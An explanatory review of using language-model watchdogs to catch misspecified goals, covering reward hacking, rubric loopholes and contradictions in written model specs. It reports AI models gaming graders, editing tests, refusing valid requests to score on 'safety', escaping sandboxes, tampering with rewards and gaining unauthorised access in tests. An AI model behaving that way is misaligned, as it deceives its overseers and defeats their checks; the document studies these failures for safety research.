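# Language-model watchdogs for detecting misspecified goals before deployment: design, limits and evaluation

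## What goal misspecification is and what a watchdog is asked to do

Goal misspecification occurs when the goal designers give an AI system (the *specified goal*) differs from what they want (the *intended goal*) in a way that changes which behaviour scores best. The designers may not have written the intended goal down. The specified goal provides the system's score or instructions, and can be a reward function (code that turns what happened into a number), a set of tests, a marking rubric or a document of rules in ordinary prose. Designers often discover the mismatch only after a system has exploited it. A *watchdog* is a tool, built on a large language model, that looks for such mismatches in advance. It inspects another system's goal, scoring or behaviour and reports what it suspects.

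### The boat race

OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) gives the best-known example, from the boat-racing video game CoastRunners. Most players take the goal to be finishing the course quickly, preferably ahead of the other boats. The game awards points for hitting targets along the route, not for progress round the course. OpenAI assumed that the score would reflect finishing and included the game in an internal benchmark. The agent it trained found an isolated lagoon where it could circle and repeatedly knock over three targets, timing each lap to hit them as they reappeared. Although it caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way along the track, it scored on average 20 percent more than human players.

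The CoastRunners example illustrates most of the subject's vocabulary. Finishing the race is the intended goal, and the game score is the specified goal. The agent is a *policy*, a rule that turns situations (here, the state of the game) into actions (steering). The *grader* is whatever turns an action or an answer into a score. In CoastRunners, it is the game's scoring code; for a language model, it may be a suite of unit tests or a second language model acting as judge. Circling in the lagoon is an *exploit*, a specific behaviour that the grader rewards and the designers would reject. *Reward hacking*, also called specification gaming, is a policy's use of exploits to gain reward.

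The boat learned to circle through reinforcement learning; nobody programmed it to. In reinforcement learning, a training program repeatedly lets the policy act, takes a score from the grader, and adjusts the policy to make high-scoring behavior more likely. A boat that happens to linger where targets reappear collects more points, so lingering becomes more common. No step in this process checks the behavior against the intended goal.

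*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, a survey by Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), defines misspecification formally. Let $x$ be a situation or prompt and $y$ the system's response. The designers' true objective is $r^*(x,y)$, which nobody can observe directly, so training uses a stand-in, $\tilde{r}(x,y)$. Misspecification occurs whenever $\tilde{r}$ fails to preserve the preference order given by $r^*$. Doubling every score would be harmless, because the same behaviour would still score highest. For training, the top of the order matters most. Ranking two poor laps in the wrong order would have had little effect in the boat-racing game, but the game scored the lagoon above a finished race, so training pushed the policy towards the lagoon.

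### A right goal wrongly learned, and plain failure

A system can also learn a wrong goal even when its grader has no faults. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent on CoinRun, a game in which a character starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The only reward was 10 points for getting the coin, which was always at the far right in the training levels. When the researchers put the coin in random places, the agent generally ignored it and ran competently to the end of the level. Getting the coin and going right had earned identical rewards throughout training, and the agent had learned to go right. This is called *goal misgeneralisation*, where a system learns a wrong goal although the specified goal was right on the training data. Placing the coin at random in 2 percent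 of the training levels greatly improved the result without any change to the reward.

Ordinary failure at a task is a separate problem. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, describe an agent that had learned to visit coloured spheres in the correct order. When the researchers turned its view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map and did nothing coherent. The agent had lost its skill, and no goal, right or wrong, explains its behaviour. Shah and colleagues use the term goal misgeneralisation only when the system still has the abilities that the intended goal requires. They also argue that it can be worse than incompetence, because a stuck agent in their environment usually scores about zero, while one that skilfully pursues the wrong goal can score far below that.

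The same paper distinguishes three objectives. The ideal objective is the one the designers have in mind, the design objective is the one they build into the training, and the revealed objective is the one that best describes what the finished system does. Misspecification is a gap between the ideal and design objectives, and misgeneralisation is a gap between the design and revealed objectives.

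It is not always clear whether a real case is misspecification or misgeneralisation. InstructGPT was a language model that OpenAI trained on human preferences to be helpful, truthful and harmless. When asked how to steal from a grocery store without getting caught, it gave detailed advice. Shah and colleagues speculate that its training contained few harmful questions, so that "give an informative answer" fitted the training data as well as the intended goal did. That would make the case misgeneralisation. But OpenAI had told the labellers who compared answers during training to put helpfulness above truthfulness and harmlessness, so they may well have preferred the shoplifting advice. In that case the scoring itself was wrong, and the case is misspecification. One InstructGPT author guessed, in private correspondence, that the labellers had been inconsistent on such questions, and Shah and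 colleagues leave the question open. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) points out that both faults can also occur together, when designers specify a goal imperfectly and the system then generalises badly from it.

The distinction determines what a watchdog has to examine. A tool that read only CoinRun's reward code should report no fault. That report would be correct, but the trained agent would still run past the coin. A tool that read the training levels might detect that the coin is always in the same place.

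Language models can also learn to represent their grader and act on what they believe it rewards, which OpenAI calls reward-seeking on its alignment blog. Such a model's behaviour can look correct throughout training. Reading rules or code can't settle whether a given model has learned this, because any fault would be in the model itself.

### Four things to inspect, at different times

A watchdog can examine four things, and they come into existence at different stages of a project.

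| What the watchdog inspects | When it exists | An example of a fault visible there |
|---|---|---|
| Written rules: instructions to labellers, rubrics, documents on how a model should behave | Before training, often before any code | Instructions that put helpfulness above harmlessness |
| Reward or grader code | Before training | Points for hitting targets and none for finishing the race |
| The training environment: levels, tasks, simulators, the files and tools an agent can reach | Before training, though developers may change it during a run | A coin that is always in the same place |
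| The trained model | From the first saved copy onwards; in final form only after training | An agent that runs to the end of the level wherever the coin lies |

"Before deployment" covers two different jobs. Before training, there is no finished policy to watch, so the watchdog has to work out from documents, code and tasks what a future policy might do. After training, the watchdog can question and observe the policy, but the policy may already have learned the wrong goal, and the auditors' tests may not reveal it. Researchers measure skill at this second job with auditing games, in which auditors examine models without knowing which of them have a deliberately planted bad goal. The two jobs overlap during long training runs, because developers save copies of the model along the way and can inspect each one.

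The environment has its own row because it can be flawed even when the scoring code is correct. Wang and colleagues sort exploits by what they attack. Some target surface features of an answer, such as length or flattery. Others take shortcuts that the grader cannot distinguish from honest work, or exploit weaknesses in a judge model. Others tamper with tools, logs or tests. For example, a coding agent that can edit the test files can pass a faultless test suite by changing it, and nobody could tell from the test results alone.

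### Why the timing matters

A reward function can be corrected before training by editing code, but after training the developer has to undo what the model has learned. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes the disruption such problems caused at a large developer. In February 2026 the company discarded three days of reinforcement learning on its model Claude Mythos Preview after staff noticed the model addressing notes to "the reviewer" in its code comments, even on tasks that mentioned no reviewer. The model was also gaming a reward meant to encourage honesty by adding excessive disclaimers. In April the company froze all changes to its production training environments for roughly a month and flagged more than 10 percent of them for problems ranging from reward hacks to broken tasks. With an earlier model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, it had missed a tendency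 to reward hack until late in training.

Late inspection can also fail. Claude models gained unauthorised access to outside systems in four incidents during cybersecurity tests. In a later assessment, Anthropic wrote that its auditing before release had not warned it of misalignment this severe. The company found no single root cause in training for the models' faulty reasoning, so the incidents are better evidence about the limits of late inspection than about misspecified goals.

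An older result explains why watching an early or weak version of a system may give little warning of trouble. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) wrote nine deliberately flawed reward functions for four simulated tasks (traffic control, pandemic policy, insulin dosing and the Atari game Riverraid). They trained agents on the flawed rewards, measured them against a separate "true" reward, and varied the size of the agents' neural networks by two to four orders of magnitude. In five of the nine cases, the true reward dropped as the networks grew. In four of those five, the agent's behavior also changed suddenly and qualitatively at some threshold of network size.

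Their clearest case is a motorway junction where the policy controls some of the cars and simulated human drivers control the rest. The designers want short journeys, but the flawed reward function rewards high average speed. Smaller networks let their cars merge from the slip road, which slows the other cars slightly. Larger networks keep their cars stopped on the slip road, so traffic flows freely on the main road, where most of the cars are. This raises the average speed, but it also raises the average journey time because the cars on the slip road aren't moving. The reward function had the same flaw at every network size, but testing a small network would not have revealed it.

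Pan and colleagues also found that the flawed and true rewards were positively correlated in most cases, so a designer who checked that the two usually moved together would have been falsely reassured. They built simple detectors that compared a suspect policy with a trusted one, but every detector scored under 60 percent on at least one of the five test sets, on a measure where guessing gives 50. Four of the nine flawed rewards did no visible damage, so a watchdog that flagged all nine would have correctly identified the flaws but given four false alarms about harm for these agents.

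Pan and colleagues tested small networks in simulators, and the trend has not held consistently in language models. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), a review for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, concludes that more capable models hack in more sophisticated ways but that results are mixed on whether they hack more often. The software company Cursor found that they generally do, except for OpenAI's GPT models. ImpossibleBench, a test of whether models cheat on coding tasks, found the same pattern, but with Claude models as the exception. SpecBench, another benchmark, found less hacking from more capable models. Pan and colleagues' experiment is best read as proof that abrupt shifts can happen, but it does not establish that they come with scale.

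The most recent reason for looking early is evidence that a model can learn other harmful behavior when it learns to cheat. Anthropic deliberately trained an Opus-class model (one of its larger models) on 80 real training environments that its monitors had caught models exploiting or its reviewers had found to be hackable. In simulated scenarios, the resulting model was prone to break out of its sandbox, the sealed-off computer it was supposed to stay in, and attack other systems. It was also willing to tamper with its own reward function and to give advice on building bioweapons to satisfy a grader. Neither the same model before this training nor several of the company's public models behaved as badly in the cybersecurity simulations. These results call for some caution because Anthropic was reporting on its own models, another language model simulated the results of every action, and hackable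 environments make up a far smaller share of an ordinary training mix. Still, the comparison with the earlier copy of the same model makes it hard to attribute the difference to anything but the added training. If so, an unnoticed flaw in a coding task can teach a model harmful behavior that extends beyond writing bad code.

### The argument for watchdogs

None of this shows that a language model can find the flaws in time. The case that it can rests on five premises.

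1. The watchdog can infer the intended goal. Designers seldom write the goal out in full, so the tool has to reconstruct it from the task description, the comments in the code and general knowledge of what people want from, say, a boat race. OpenAI had a similar hope in 2016: a system trained on many games might work out a "common sense" reward that puts finishing first, since that is what racing games are usually about. It also saw how this could go wrong. A system used to games with a small penalty for leaving the road might conclude that leaving the road is never serious.

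2. It can find behaviour that betrays that goal. A general remark that points are not the same as winning does not help much. The useful warning names the lagoon, and to produce it the tool would need to know how the targets were laid out and that they reappear, as well as the scoring rule.

3. It can tell which of that behaviour will occur. Most graders have more conceivable flaws than anyone has time to repair, and some never matter in practice. One proposed measure, exposure, multiplies how often a policy already tries an exploit by how often the grader accepts it.

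4. Its warnings can be checked. For the boat this is easy: steer to the lagoon, circle for a while and read the score. Elsewhere someone has to judge whether a warning is a *false alarm*, a report of a fault in something that is in fact sound, and people get this wrong too. At Anthropic, human reviewers sometimes dismissed automated flags on training environments as false positives, and flawed environments stayed in training longer than they should have.

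5. Its errors are not those of the system it inspects. The watchdog is a language model, and often the policy and the grader are too. If a judge model gives full marks to a confident but empty answer, a watchdog built on a similar model may see nothing wrong with it either, and its clean report is then worth very little.

Some of these premises matter more than others. If the watchdog has misread the intent, being good at finding exploits will not help, because it will look for departures from the wrong goal. A watchdog that cannot forecast which exploits will occur may still be useful where checking is easy, because the designers can try every exploit on its list. The need for forecasting also depends on the stage, since some of a trained model's behavior can be observed, while the effects of a reward function that has not yet been used to train a policy can only be forecast.

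## Reading reward functions and scoring rubrics for loopholes

In *static review*, someone gives a language model the task description and the reward function or rubric, and asks what unwanted behaviour would score highest. The name follows static analysis in software, where programmers look for bugs in source code without running it. Static review takes fewer resources than other watchdogs because it needs no trained policy and runs no code, and designers can do it on the day they write the reward function.

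### From intent to correction

A static review has four steps. First, the model writes down what the designers appear to want, so that they can object. Second, it lists behaviours that would score well, including ones the designers would never have considered. Third, it compares these behaviours with the stated intent, looking for cases where a worse behaviour scores higher than a better one. Fourth, it proposes a correction and repeats the steps on the corrected version, because corrections often introduce new flaws.

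In an invented example, a company wants a car to bring passengers safely to their destination. The reward function gives +1 for every 100 metres driven and −10 for every crash, and the car can keep driving after a crash. A reviewer might calculate the car's score for four possible days.

| Behaviour (all figures invented) | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Stays parked | no distance, no crash | 0 |
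| Drives 10 km to the destination without a crash and stops | 100 × 1 | 100 |
| Drives 110 km and crashes every 1.1 km | 1,100 × 1 − 100 × 10 | 100 |
| Circles a car park for 100 km without a crash | 1,000 × 1 | 1,000 |

A car that crashes every 1.1 km earns 11 points between crashes and loses 10 for each crash, so it scores higher than a parked car. After a hundred crashes, its score equals that of a car that completed its trip perfectly. The highest score therefore goes to a car that keeps crashing and never delivers its passengers, much like the boat in the lagoon.

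The obvious correction is a bigger penalty. If the penalty for a crash is $P$ points, driving scores more than parking whenever the car covers more than $P/10$ kilometres between crashes. Designers who think a car should stay parked if it crashes more than once in 500,000 km would need a penalty of 5 million points. The car could still earn points by circling the car park, since it never crashes there. To prevent this, the reviewer could replace the points for distance with 100 points for each arrival, but the break-even crash rate would then depend on trip length. With the same penalty, a car on 10-km trips breaks even at one crash in 500,000 km, and a car on 1-km trips at one in 50,000 km. Repeating the four steps should reveal this problem.

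### Pairs of outcomes that nobody disputes

The comparison step already existed as a pencil-and-paper method. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, proposed choosing two courses of events that people rank without hesitation, adding up the reward for each, and seeing whether the totals come out in the same order. In symbols, a sound reward function satisfies

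$$\tau_A \prec \tau_B \iff G(\tau_A) < G(\tau_B)$$

where $\tau_A$ and $\tau_B$ are the two courses of events, $\prec$ means "is less preferred than" and $G$ is the total reward. A single pair that breaks the rule proves that there is a flaw.

Knox and colleagues reviewed 19 publications on reinforcement learning for driving and studied ten of them closely. Their main comparison was between the total reward for a drive that goes well until the car crashes halfway and the total for a car that stays parked. In a lecture, *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems*, Knox gives a simple example in which four steps of progress at +1 each and a crash at −1 add up to +3, while the parked car gets 0. Nine of the ten publications allowed this calculation, and in seven of those nine the reward function gave the crash a higher total than the parked car.

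The other two ranked the pair correctly but failed a harder test, which measures how likely a crash can be before driving scores worse than parking. In the lecture's worked example, a successful trip scores 10, a parked car 0 and a crash −50, so the order is right. But a policy that succeeds on nine trips in ten and crashes on the other averages 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4, which still beats staying parked. The break-even success probability $p$ satisfies $0 = 10p - 50(1-p)$, which gives $p = 5/6$, so driving scores higher on average than parking as long as the car crashes on fewer than one trip in six.

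Knox and colleagues converted each published function's break-even point into kilometres per collision and compared it with estimates for American drivers. None of the nine functions required safer driving than a drunk 16- or 17-year-old's. Even under the strictest, a car that crashed 2,000 times as often as the drunk teenager would still score above a parked one. One of the nine came from a racing video game, where real-world standards hardly apply. Knox and colleagues accept that a severe collision penalty can lead an inexperienced agent to learn never to move, which some designers would cite in defence of a mild one. They would instead start with a small penalty and raise it to its true value as the driving improves.

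This method requires fairly little of a language model. The model has to know that a crash is worse than a parked car and do some arithmetic, which it can hand to a few lines of code. It also needs a full description of the problem, and designers often leave parts out. Only one of the ten closely studied papers thoroughly described its reward function, time steps, conditions for ending a run and discounting of later rewards. Knox and colleagues got the missing details by writing to the researchers. A model that sees only the formula may have to guess whether a crash ends the run. The method also catches only flaws for which someone proposes a revealing pair to compare. For example, comparing a crash with a parked car would not have exposed the car that circles the car park.

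### Flaws in wording

Rubrics leave more to interpretation. The reward is typically a weighted sum, $r(x,y) = \sum_k w_k\, s(c_k, x, y)$, where $s$ is the mark a judge gives response $y$ to prompt $x$ on criterion $c_k$, and $w_k$ is the criterion's weight. A reviewer can check the weights in the same way as the driving reward. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that safety has a weight of 0.7 and helpfulness 0.3. Refusing every request then guarantees a reward of 0.7, while a perfectly helpful answer that the judge gives half marks for safety gets 0.65.

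The marks themselves are harder to predict because they depend on how a judge interprets the words. Shan and Shao (2026), in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, describe policies that pad their answers to satisfy "completeness", refuse valid requests to satisfy "safety", or repeat the rubric's own vocabulary, for instance by declaring that they have ensured safety. They attribute all three behaviors to criteria that name a quality without defining what counts as having it, though they present this as a synthesis of the literature, not an established finding. Their account suggests that a reviewer could describe, for each criterion, the worst answer that still fits its wording.

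Sometimes the flaw is in the task text. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) describes a model that learned to write programs in Dafny, a language with a verifier that checks code against a formal specification. One task asked for the remaining area of a farm, and its specification included a helper function that already computed the answer. The model returned the helper's result and could collect the full reward. The training also gave partial credit for code that built but did not verify, and the model drifted towards templates that build. Both flaws were visible before training, though they are easier to see once a policy has exploited them.

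### Experiments with model reviewers

*Language Models as Efficient Reward Function Searchers for Custom-Environment Multi-Objective Reinforcement* (Xie, Xu and colleagues, 2024) reports an early test of a language model as a *reward critic*. GPT-4o first wrote reward code for simulated mobile agents that collect data, with separate code for each requirement, such as avoiding collisions or saving energy. The researchers then prompted it to list possible reasons why a piece of code fails, recheck the environment's code and the requirement, and write a corrected version. The critic found the error when they reversed one sign so that collisions earned a reward instead of a penalty. When they instead gave the model the whole reward function with its numerical results, it only adjusted the weights, even after being told that the code contained errors.

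Asking about one requirement at a time may therefore help, but the experiment is weak evidence for static review because it tested only one planted error. The requirement (zero collisions) was explicit, so the critic didn't have to infer intent. The method also had the model judge from training logs whether each piece of code met its requirement, so the critic was explaining a known failure, which is easier than predicting one.

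Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, studied a larger sample of faulty rewards, drawn from functions that Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote for 13 simulated tasks, nine of them in small grid worlds. In one of these, DoorKey, an agent must find a key, open a door and reach a goal. The environment gives a reward only at the end, which a randomly exploring agent may never reach, so the model had to add bonuses for intermediate steps. Two faults dominated. The first was *reward flooding*, where small repeated rewards outweigh the reward for finishing. Although the instructions had told the model to use one-time bonuses and avoid continuous rewards, one function gave +0.02 for every step forward, and the agent walked in circles and solved the task about 5 percent of the time. The second was misreading the interface, for example by confusing the numbers that stand for actions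 or by using data fields that do not exist.

To repair these functions, the researchers trained an agent briefly on each one and sent the results back to the model for rewriting, up to three times. If the average reward was high but the success rate was low, the feedback included a warning about reward hacking. They also tried reduced versions of the feedback to find out which part helped.

| Reward function | DoorKey (8×8 grid), success | KeyCorridor, success |
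|---|---|---|
| Environment's own reward only | 2.3% | 11.7% |
| Model's first attempt | 58.3% | 31.2% |
| Rewritten with success rate and average reward | 68.6% | 11.5% |
| Rewritten with those figures and a list of common faults | 87.6% | 70.7% |
| Rewritten with figures, list and a diagnosis of the run | 97.6% | 86.7% |

The row for the list of common faults is the most relevant to static review, because a designer can easily paste such a list into any prompt. On KeyCorridor, the list accounts for most of the improvement. The further gain from diagnosing each run could be due to chance, since results varied widely between repetitions. But every rewritten function also drew on figures from a training run, so the table does not show how well the list would work for a model that only reads the reward function. Rewriting also did not help on every task. In FourRooms, which has an open layout,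 agents did best with no added reward.

The diagnoses also produced false alarms. In a small rerun with three repetitions, Wang, Tang and colleagues switched off the warning for reward hacking, and success on KeyCorridor rose from 71 to 100 percent. They suspect that the warning had fired on working reward functions and led the model to make them worse.

One part of the study comes close to measuring how well a model names flaws. The researchers labelled 49 of the reward functions by their main fault and had another model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, label them independently. When Sonnet named one of the two most common faults, its label matched theirs in 32 of 34 cases. It recognised all 17 misread interfaces but only 15 of the 23 cases of flooding. These are respectable results for sorting faults into kinds, but all 49 functions had already gone through the repair process, so the exercise doesn't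 measure how often Sonnet would find fault with a sound reward function.

Gallego (2025), in *Specification Self-Correction*, starts from the idea that a model may understand a loophole better after using it. In his procedure, the model answers a task under a tainted rubric, explains why its answer is good by that rubric, rewrites the rubric in light of both, and answers again under the new version. For creative writing, Gallego added a fake scoring function to each rubric that promised full marks for any text containing an arbitrary word such as "exorbitant". Across five models with 48 tasks each, 59 percent of first answers contained the trap word, against 3.2 percent after the rewrite. Telling the models not to game the rubric left the average at about 42 percent. In a coding test with two agents and eight tasks each, a planted note described a benchmark as measuring whether every text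 had some pointless feature, such as ending in a question. The rate of gaming fell from 69 percent to zero.

The drop is large, but the models may not have recognised a loophole. When they used the trap word, they were in a sense obeying the writing prompt's instruction to maximise their score. The fake scoring function was labelled "INTERNAL, do NOT release this", and the rewritten rubric was meant for use with other models, so a model could have left the function out just because of the label. There is some evidence of real recognition, since in one coding example the model noted in its critique that the user had never asked for the planted feature. But there was no condition in which a model rewrote the rubric without exploiting it first, so we don't know whether the exploiting helps or whether plain static review would do as well. Gallego also warns that real misspecification is often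 subtler than a planted trap.

### Does the model know what the designers want?

These experiments barely test the first premise, that a watchdog can infer the intended goal, because the researchers mostly supplied it. Xie and colleagues wrote out numerical requirements, and Wang, Tang and colleagues described each task's aim. Gallego's models had to infer the purpose from the rest of the rubric, but it is easy to see that a film review need not contain the word "exorbitant".

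The same goes for an experiment with a sound reward. Nait El Barj and Sautory (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning from LLM Feedback to Counteract Goal Misgeneralization*, trained a mouse in a maze to find cheese that always lay towards the upper right corner. They gave GPT-4 Turbo a description of the set-up and sample runs, and asked how the agent might fail to generalise its goal. In 80 percent of queries, GPT-4 Turbo identified that the training could not distinguish the cheese from its location. This is goal misgeneralisation, as in CoinRun, and the question had asked directly about that kind of failure. Nait El Barj and Sautory set aside the other possible flaws GPT-4 Turbo raised, so they did not count false alarms.

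An older dispute also concerns whether language models grasp what people want without a full statement of it. Matthew Barnett (2023), in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, distinguishes between an AI understanding human values, someone specifying those values in a form that others can consult, and an AI caring about them. He argues that specification has progressed because GPT-4 could tell good outcomes from bad ones almost as reliably as an average person, in text that anyone could read. In his view, researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute had expected this to be hard. He cites Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay about a wish to get one's mother out of a burning building. The wish specifies only her distance from the building's centre, not that she should survive. He also cites a 2017 talk in which Nate Soares used Mickey Mouse's enchanted broom, which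 floods the room when told to fill a cauldron, as a fairly realistic picture of AI.

The reply is that whether AI would understand human values was never in dispute. Soares has written that most of the alignment problem is pointing a powerful mind at any chosen goal, and that choosing the goal is a much smaller part. Yudkowsky says that he always expected advanced AI to predict human judgements well, and that the essay about the wish concerned how much information an AI's own preferences would have to contain. Barnett grants that neither of them predicted an AI ignorant of human values, but maintains that they also presented specification as a serious difficulty, and that this difficulty has shrunk.

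A watchdog only has to judge, so it can use what Barnett describes whether or not his critics are right. If he is right, a designer can describe the car with a hundred crashes to a language model and get a usable verdict. That verdict may not help anyone build a policy that cares about passengers, as his critics argue, but the reviewer was not trying to build one. Their objection applies after the reward is corrected, when a policy trained on the better reward may still learn a wrong goal. Barnett also notes that a system that merely understands values might lie about them or stay silent. This worry does apply to watchdogs, so designers have to judge a watchdog by what it reports.

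Barnett considers it unreasonable to demand that a model's moral judgement be better than a human's. The demand makes more sense when the model's verdicts serve directly as the reward, because training then pushes the policy towards behaviour the model rates too highly. If the model only reads the reward function once, before training, the policy is not optimised against its verdicts, so human-level judgement should be more useful.

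A reviewer can know what people generally want without knowing what these designers want. Knox and colleagues point out that a driving reward has to serve passengers, manufacturers, regulators and pedestrians, and that the right balance depends on the region and even on how the same car is used. A reviewer cannot tell from common sense whether a particular company would accept one crash in 500,000 km. The outcome-pair check avoids this problem by using only pairs on which everyone agrees. For finer judgments, the designers have to correct the model's written statement of their intent. A formal alternative, inverse reward design, treats the reward they wrote as evidence of what they meant.

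### From a flaw on paper to a reachable one

A mismatched pair proves that a reward function is flawed, but not that any policy will exploit the flaw. Although seven of the nine driving rewards ranked a crash above a parked car, Knox and colleagues saw no blatantly catastrophic loopholes in the driving literature. They suspect that trial and error had removed them. All eight research teams that described their design process had trained an agent, looked at its behaviour and adjusted the reward until they were satisfied. These adjustments may not protect against a different learning algorithm or a longer training run, which could produce behaviour that the original agent never tried, even with the same reward function.

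Reading therefore yields only suspected exploits, and someone has to run each one against the grader to confirm that it works. Whether the invented car can circle a car park depends on the map, and whether it will do so depends on what the policy tries early in training. In one *SimHack* (2026) set-up, the model is told that a function called run_tests() will evaluate its solution but is never shown the function, so it can write its own version that always passes. A careful reader could spot that loophole, but to learn how often a model exploits it, the experimenters sampled the untrained model 1,024 times on each problem. Designers who skip such checks and rewrite the reward after every plausible warning may also do damage, as the false alarms on KeyCorridor suggest.

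## Testing written rules of conduct for contradictions and gaps

Many language models get part of their goal from a document written in ordinary prose, such as OpenAI's Model Spec or Anthropic's constitution. Unlike reward code, which always returns a number, even if it is the wrong one, such a document may not settle what the model should do. According to *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026), these documents contain broad objectives, prohibitions, rules, ways of resolving conflicts, and character traits such as honesty.

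*Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) describes how Constitutional AI, a method from Anthropic, turns written principles into a training signal. A model criticises and rewrites its own answers using a principle drawn at random from a list. Later, a judge model picks the better of two answers using another randomly drawn principle, and these choices supply the reward. The specified goal therefore consists of both the text and the judge's interpretation of it.

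### Conflicts, gaps and loose wording

Two principles can conflict so that every answer breaks one of them. Xie, Pawagi and colleagues (2026) found such a case in the Model Spec, described in *Detecting Inconsistencies in Model Specifications with LLM-as-Verifier Reasoning*. A developer asks for a translation of "Canberra is the capital of New Zealand" and nothing else, because a program will process the output. Under one rule, the assistant should carry out such a task without comment, but under another, it should point out false premises.

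A document can also leave a case undecided. Berlin and Swanda (2026), in *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation*, give an example from a definition of hate speech for content moderators. A user asks for a persuasive article arguing that the death toll of the Armenian Genocide was grossly inflated. The definition covers glorifying hate but does not mention genocide denial.

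A rule can also have several reasonable readings. He and colleagues gave GPT-4 control of an imaginary lift under Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics. The first law forbids a robot to let a human come to harm, but it does not settle which harms count for more. When a couple asked to go to the lobby during a lockdown for a deadly virus, GPT-4 locked them in the lift to keep them safe. Told later that some time had passed, it released them because confinement might now do more harm.

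Gaps are the hardest flaws to find. *Can LLMs help find Ambiguities in Protocol Specifications?* (2026), which concerns technical protocols, explains that a reader can look for a contradiction in the text but finds a missing case only by thinking of a situation that exposes it. Fixing a gap requires a new rule, while fixing loose wording requires narrowing an existing one.

### Searching by disagreement

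In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) had three models write user requests that set two values against each other. They drew 150,000 random pairs from a list of 3,307 values that Claude models had expressed in real conversations. One request, which set doing the task as asked against business optimisation, was for a paragraph, with no caveats, promising a company's board that moving to the cloud would definitely save 50 percent on IT costs. The researchers also made versions in which the user already leaned towards one of the values. The resulting set had over 410,000 scenarios, about 300,000 of them clearly distinct.

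Twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI answered the requests. For each scenario, Claude 4 Opus wrote a scale of possible answers, from 0 for strongly opposing a value to 6 for strongly favouring it, and the researchers used the scale to score the real answers. They defined disagreement among a set of models $M$ on scenario $x$ as

$$D(x,M) = \max_{v \in \{v_1,v_2\}} \mathrm{STD}\big(\{r_i^v\}_{i \in M}\big)$$

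where $r_i^v$ is model $i$'s score on value $v$ and STD is the standard deviation. If five models score 1, 1, 1, 5 and 5 on one value, $D$ is about 2 or higher. The researchers counted anything from 1.5 up as high, and more than 70,000 scenarios showed wide disagreement across most of the models.

To find out whether disagreement points to faulty rules, Zhang and colleagues gave three judge models the full Model Spec and answers from five OpenAI models trained to follow it. The judges marked each answer compliant, non-compliant or ambiguous, and the majority decided. The researchers treated unanimous failure as a sign of a fault in the document, because if five quite different answers all fail, perhaps no answer could have passed.

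| Verdict on the five OpenAI models | Random scenarios | High disagreement among all twelve models | High disagreement among the five |
|---|---|---|---|
| All pass | 76.1% | 39.3% | 17.9% |
| At least one flagged | 23.9% | 60.7% | 82.1% |
| All flagged | 1.1% | 3.6% | 5.1% |

When the researchers grouped scenarios by how much the five models disagreed, all five failed in 0.7 percent of scenarios in the lowest group and 9.7 percent in the highest. Disagreement is therefore useful for deciding which scenarios to read first, but it is a poor basis for a final judgment, because even in the highest group at least one model passed in about nine scenarios out of ten.

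Most of the increase in unanimous failure in the table accompanies a general increase in rule-breaking, which hard requests could cause even if the document had no faults. Among scenarios where at least one model failed, all five failed in 4.6 percent of the random ones (1.1 divided by 23.9) and 6.2 percent of those where the five models disagreed. Zhang and colleagues reasonably argue that varied answers should make it more likely that at least one is acceptable, so unanimous failure should become rarer if the rules are sound. They also give examples of real contradictions, such as one between assuming good intentions and withholding risky information, but they do not report how many flagged scenarios were traced to a fault in the text.

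Disagreement among the three judges adds uncertainty to the results. Each pair agreed on 67.5 to 76.8 percent of answers, and Fleiss' kappa for all three was 0.42, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Claude 4 Sonnet flagged 48.1 percent of answers, while the other two each flagged about 36 percent. In one case, a parent asked for a homeschool science curriculum without evolution or climate change. OpenAI's o3 judged the resulting outline acceptable because nothing in it was false, but Claude 4 Sonnet judged that it broke the rule on factual accuracy by leaving out established theories.

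Zhang and colleagues see such disagreements between judges as further evidence of unclear rules, which seems right here. But the same judges decide which answers count as violations, so the measured failure rates are least reliable where the rules are vaguest. If an answer counts as a violation when any one judge flags it, the rate of unanimous failure in the highest group rises from 9.7 to 49.4 percent.

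### From a disagreement to a corrected clause

Berlin and Swanda, who work at Cisco, use disagreement between models to edit a constitution. Their constitutions define labels such as harassment and do not govern a model's own conduct, though the procedure could apply to either. Models from several vendors read the full draft and label the same conversations. When their labels differ, an AI agent traces the difference to a section, describes the ambiguity and drafts an edit. A person accepts, changes or rejects the edit, and the models label the same conversations again to check that the edit worked and broke nothing else.

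Models given a one-paragraph definition disagreed with Claude Opus 4.6 on roughly 2 to 66 of every 1,000 real ChatGPT conversations. Given the full constitution, the stronger models disagreed on fewer than 3 per 1,000. The constitution can run to over 300 lines, so the comparison is better evidence for detailed definitions than for the editing procedure.

The harassment constitution provides better evidence for the procedure. Its first version excluded political criticism of public figures, and it missed 65 percent of the harassment in a benchmark. Of the 26 missed cases, 17 were requests to invent defamatory claims about named politicians. After several rounds of edits, the miss rate fell to 48 percent, which is still high. Models can also agree perfectly on an exclusion that the designers made too broad. Berlin and Swanda warn that some disagreements reveal no gap, that some drafted edits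 misled the reviewers, and that they have not systematically evaluated the edits' quality.

The person approving an edit has to watch for changes of meaning. He and colleagues automated the rewriting. They had one judge model apply each rule in 12 ways borrowed from legal interpretation, such as reading it narrowly by its wording or broadly by its purpose, and searched for rewordings that brought the 12 verdicts together. They measured disagreement by entropy,

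$$D_c(s) = -\sum_y P(y)\log P(y)$$

where $P(y)$ is the share of readings of rule $c$ that give verdict $y$ on scenario $s$. It is 0 when all readings agree.

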